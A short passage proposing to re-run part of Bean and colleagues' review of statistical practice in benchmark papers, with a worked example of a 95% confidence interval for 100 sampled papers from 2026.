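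It would take little work to test how long such findings last by repeating part of an old review. For example, a team could answer Bean and colleagues' questions for 100 randomly chosen benchmark papers from 2026. If 30 of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates, the 95% confidence interval would be about 22% to 40%, enough to show that practice had improved since the original review, which found 16%.
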